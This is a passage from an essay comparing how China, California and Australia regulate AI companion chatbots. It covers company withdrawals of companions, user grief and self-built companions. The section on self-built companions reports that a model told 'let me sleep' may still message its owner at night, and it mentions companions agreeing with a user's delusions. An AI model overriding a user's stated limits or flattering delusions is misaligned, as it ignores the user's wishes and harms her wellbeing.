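The agencies did change the text. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, aisafetychina compared the draft with the final version and found the final one easier for companies and stricter about children. The draft covered any service that interacted emotionally with people, which could have included almost every chatbot, while the final version covers only continuing emotional interaction. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm, but the agencies replaced this with "necessary intervention measures." They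 also narrowed a rule that companies get each user's consent before training on any conversation, so that it applies only to sensitive personal information.

Most of these changes solved problems for companies. Users gained from at least one of them, because a stranger suddenly joining a conversation they thought was private could make a crisis worse, as the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned. This comparison doesn't show whether heavy users wrote in, or whether anyone acted on what they wrote.

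The draft contained reminders, crisis procedures and rules for minors, but no ban on companions for adults, so even a heavy user who read it closely in January would have had little warning of the decisions that hurt adult users most. Companies made those decisions when they chose how to comply, after the public consultation had ended.

China ratified the UN disability convention in 2008, so it has a duty to consult disabled people's organisations about policies that concern them. The Measures encourage companion services for "special populations" and the elderly, so it is hard to argue that they don't concern disabled people. Accepting comments by email for a month would not by itself satisfy the duty to consult.

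### Why some companions disappeared and others stayed

In the weeks around 15 July, three of China's largest technology companies withdrew the "agents" in their general assistants. These were chatbots that users had created, each with its own name, personality and conversation history. Some were lovers, and others imitated relatives who had died. Specialised companion apps mostly stayed open. Yuan and colleagues collected the companies' notices and press reports about them.

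| Service | What the company did with companions | What came with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Ended its agent feature on 30 June | Records disappeared from view, so users had to copy them beforehand |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Ended agents by 15 July, though some notices said 10 July | Access to records ended too, after an offer to export them |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Ended agents on 15 July | Users could view and save records until 15 October |
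| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Kept them, and let users create new ones | Two-hour reminders, and blocks on interaction in minor mode |
| Xingye | Kept them | Minors had to give a guardian's details, saw fewer characters and could not log in from 22:00 to 06:00 |
| Zhumengdao | Kept them | Promised a review of existing content, clearer labels and better handling of complaints |

The Measures alone can't explain this pattern. Under the same law and on the same day, ByteDance closed companions in Doubao but kept them in Maoxiang, and it directed Doubao's users there. In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, an article for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 崔 (2026) reported that Doubao's notice attributed the closure to an adjustment of product functions and did not mention the Measures. Huang Wenhong, one of the experts 崔 interviewed, said the rules set safety limits on custom agents rather than abruptly halting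 them. A commentary from the state news agency, 新华网's *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026), praised platforms for taking agents offline on their own initiative.

Still, the law probably had something to do with the closures, since they clustered around the date it took effect. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told 崔 that the withdrawals were closely related to the agents' long-term memory and fixed roles, which make users feel that they are talking to a real person. The Measures target these features. Users had created large numbers of agents with little review, and the company would have been responsible for all of them.

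The penalties may be one reason why a general assistant and a companion app might respond differently. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which ByteDance would hardly notice, but the authorities can also stop a service from registering new users or order it to close. Keeping companions would have put Doubao, a huge general product, at risk for the sake of a side feature, while Maoxiang would have no product without them. This is an inference from the companies' incentives, and their real motives may have been different. Some users suspected that ByteDance wanted them on an app that made more money.

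Vague wording probably made companies more cautious. While the Measures were still a draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a test for "emotional interaction". An AI system would have to meet two of three conditions: it actively recognises the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies to what it recognises, and it has a structured style of empathy. Companies could check their products against such a test. Without one, an engineer who has to decide whether a particular AI grandmother induces dependence may find it easier to delete every character of that kind. If a regulator writes a broad prohibition and leaves companies to choose the easiest way to comply, it bears some responsibility for closures it didn't order. The Garante's order was narrower, but Luka's response was similar.

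### What Chinese users lost

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She told the Associated Press that she never got to say goodbye, and compared the experience to parents forcing a couple apart (ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, 2026). She said ByteDance's other app wasn't the same. In September, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) was still reporting an "emotional void" among some users.

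Yuan and colleagues give the fullest account. They searched RedNote, a Chinese social network also known as Xiaohongshu, for posts from 10 April to 10 August 2026. A language model sorted 4,035 posts with images and kept 1,556 that seemed relevant. The researchers drew 120 of these at random, with quotas for date, length and number of comments. Only 89 were still online when they collected the discussions, which contained 1,425 usable comments and 2,005 replies. They published paraphrases to protect users' privacy.

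Many users tried to take their companions elsewhere. They exported conversations, rewrote the instructions that defined a character, and tested the copy on things it ought to remember. Some were content. One said the companion still talked naturally and knew details of their earlier conversations. But another user found that the new version invented past events, and a third said the change in the companion's manner was like losing a lover for a second time.

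Article 16 entitles users to request a complete copy of their chat history, but the copy alone did not always preserve what they valued. The new service also had to use the history in conversation, and its model had to sound familiar. Some people also needed the companion to send messages first, as it used to. Other users kept the old account untouched in case the company relented, and a few said goodbye and stopped using their companions.

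Users who wanted to rebuild a companion at home needed equipment and skill. When one commenter recommended this, another replied that they had no computer. Volunteers shared export tools and tutorials, and some sorted strangers' conversation records for them. Their help was generous, but the companies could have done this work before closing the feature.

### Whom users blamed, and what they proposed

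Users disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the government, and one of them compared the platforms to examinees who were given too little time and then blamed for failing. Others blamed the companies, suspecting that Doubao preferred business customers or was moving people to a paid product. One user argued that if the new rules explained Doubao's closure, more permissive apps should have faced restrictions too, and urged others not to move to Maoxiang. A commenter answered that the comparison was unfair because Maoxiang had different safeguards and was built for role-play.

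Participants reasoned better than the stereotype of a distraught companion user would suggest. They read the Measures, tested which accounts still worked and corrected one another's mistakes. They could not settle the question because the companies had not explained which changes they thought the law required. Yuan and colleagues recommend that companies separate legal requirements from their own choices when they announce a change, which would cost almost nothing.

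The lack of explanation also encouraged other theories. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu who was not especially attached to AI, told the Associated Press that she suspected the government of wanting women to have more children. The AP reported that many people in China shared her suspicion. There is no evidence for it in the Measures, but the government could have rebutted it more easily if it had answered users' objections in public.

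Users' proposals were mostly moderate. One participant would have accepted identity verification or reasonable charges if established relationships could continue. Others suggested:

- stronger protection for minors, with adults free to choose a companion's role
- time reminders, or limits on particular functions instead of whole companions
- reasons for decisions about an account, and a way to appeal
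- longer notice, complete exports and help with moving
- read-only access to old conversations after a companion closes

The Measures already contained weaker versions of several of these requests, and users asked regulators and companies to go further. The people Eom and colleagues interviewed had similarly asked for warning, continuity and somewhere to appeal.

They also argued over tactics. Some Doubao users wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews to pressure ByteDance, and some called people who moved there traitors. Maoxiang's users objected that they and their companions had done nothing wrong. Anyone who reserves panel seats for "companion users" should expect such conflict, because users whose service survives have reason to keep quiet and users who have lost their companions have little reason to compromise.

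The study can't show how common any of these experiences was. People who post on RedNote about losing a companion are probably more distressed than those who don't, and some commenters may never have had a companion. The search terms included "AI lover" and "opposition to AI-agent removal", so the search could easily have missed people who were relieved to be free of a companion. The study also excluded videos. Of the 34 posts selected from after the closures, 14 had disappeared, leaving little evidence about the period of adjustment. The discussions include almost nothing from parents of the children the ban was meant to protect.

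Zhang (2026), in the South China Morning Post column *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also look for ways to support people who seek comfort. This applies whatever one thinks of companions, because someone who turned to an AI partner out of loneliness is still lonely after the partner is gone. Song's experience of starting her first job in a city where she had no friends her own age is fairly common.

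### California and Australia

California kept companions legal but made companies answerable for specific failures. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect the following January. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. They must also have a published protocol for conversations about suicide that includes referring people to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind that user every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. They must also take steps to keep the companion from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

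According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese officials prescribe measures and inspect companies, while California lets people injured by a violation sue for damages. Companies in California therefore have more freedom to decide how to prevent harm, but they may have to pay if they fail. Neither approach had a track record at scale when Singer and Sheehan compared them.

SB 243 lets adults keep affectionate AI companions, and it gave Californian companies little reason to withdraw them. But it lacks two protections that matter to heavy users: a right to copy a companion's memories and a requirement that companies give notice before closing a service. On paper, Li Linlin had more protection against losing her AI boyfriend than a Californian would have had when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which was the company's decision, not a government's.

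The right to sue under SB 243 also covers some kinds of injury but not others. Megan Garcia, who lost her son, supported the bill, and a parent in her position could use it to sue a company with no suicide protocol. A user whose companion vanishes overnight has no claim, because the company has not broken any of the bill's rules. Companies that fear lawsuits may also do more than the law requires. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18 in November 2025, which SB 243 does not require.

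Since March 2026, Australia has required companion services to keep sexual material and content about self-harm away from minors, with age checks where necessary, under industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025. A further Australian proposal in October 2026 addressed chatbots that seek emotional intimacy with their users.

Much would depend on what counts as seeking intimacy. A chatbot that messages a user at midnight to say it misses them is plainly doing so. It is harder to classify one that returns a declaration of love after an adult has asked it to. A rule against the midnight message would restrict the company's design, and many heavy users could support it. Banning the requested reply would also override the adult's request, so it would need a much better justification.

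### Companions that people run themselves

Rules like these apply to companies that offer a service, but some users now assemble their own companions from a general model, a memory file and a few programs. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified a companion. Nine described their companion as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before they started.

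These companions can act while the user is away. A timer starts the model, which might write a diary entry about waiting all afternoon and then send a message. Assistants use the same mechanism to keep track of tasks. The companion projects stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship more often than the assistants did, and they treated the relationship itself as a reason to contact the user.

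A builder can enforce a limit on a companion more reliably with code than with an instruction to the model. For example, a user who doesn't want messages at night can write a program that blocks anything sent between 23:00 and 07:00, and the companion can't override it. If she only adds an instruction such as "let me sleep", the model may still message her one night because it predicts that she would want to hear from it. The two systems look the same in conversation. Participants who had written the timers themselves still felt that the companion was making its own choices, and they usually added firm limits only after something had gone wrong.

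Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so they can't say how often a companion ignores an instruction. They also recruited people who had already built something and kept up the relationship, so they would have missed anyone who gave up or came to harm early on.

Very little of the oversight described so far reaches these women. The Chinese Measures cover services offered to the public, which excludes a companion someone runs for herself, and SB 243 binds operators. If a self-built companion encouraged its owner through three sleepless nights, no company would notice and nobody would call her emergency contact.

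The companies that supply the models keep some control. Most self-built companions send each message to a commercial model, so the supplier's training still affects the reply, and the supplier can cut off access or retire the model. RedNote users warned one another about this risk. A person who runs an open model on her own computer avoids it, but she also avoids almost all outside supervision. Developers of popular open-source projects also have influence, because beginners tend to keep the defaults. If a project came with night-time limits in its code and a plain list of what the companion had stored about its owner, many users would be better protected than any regulator could make them.

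A woman who builds her own companion has to rely on her own judgment and her friends' to spot problems, whereas people who built their own insulin systems could also check their glucose readings. She may be the best person to decide what the companion does, but it is nobody's job to notice if she is mistaken.

When a government or company removes ordinary companions, the most eager and capable users can move to alternatives with fewer safeguards, while users who have no computer or technical friends are left with no companion. Regulators should account for both groups when they estimate what a restriction will achieve.

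### What the losses can't be weighed against

Some of the harm from excluding users was avoidable. Luka's partial reversal within weeks suggests that it could have kept erotic role-play for existing adult users. In China, nothing in the Measures prevented companies from offering longer notice, a complete export and a last conversation. Users could have explained in April that a chat log doesn't bring a companion back, and the companies would have had three months to respond. Li Linlin could have said goodbye to her boyfriend, though she would still have lost him if ByteDance and its rivals were determined to close the feature.

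These cases don't show that giving users a vote would have produced better rules, because no government tried it. They also don't show that the restrictions were wrong, because the people they helped have no reason to post about it. These could include a teenager whom Article 14 kept from becoming attached to an AI partner, or a man whose companion stopped agreeing with his delusions.

The benefit could be large but hard to detect. If 5 million people lost a companion and this prevented one suicide for every 100,000 of them, it would save 50 lives. In a country with about 100,000 suicides a year, that change would be too small to notice in the national figures, while the grief of the other users would fill social media for weeks. If the closures instead caused 50 suicides among people who had relied on a companion at night, those deaths would be just as hard to see in the national figures.

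Researchers could get better evidence with the companies' help. ByteDance closed companions in Doubao but kept them in Maoxiang, so it could follow similar users of both apps and compare how they were doing six months later. China also bans virtual partners only for people under 18. People who are 17 and people who have just turned 18 are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their sleep, friendships or hospital visits would be some of the first real evidence about what the ban prevents.
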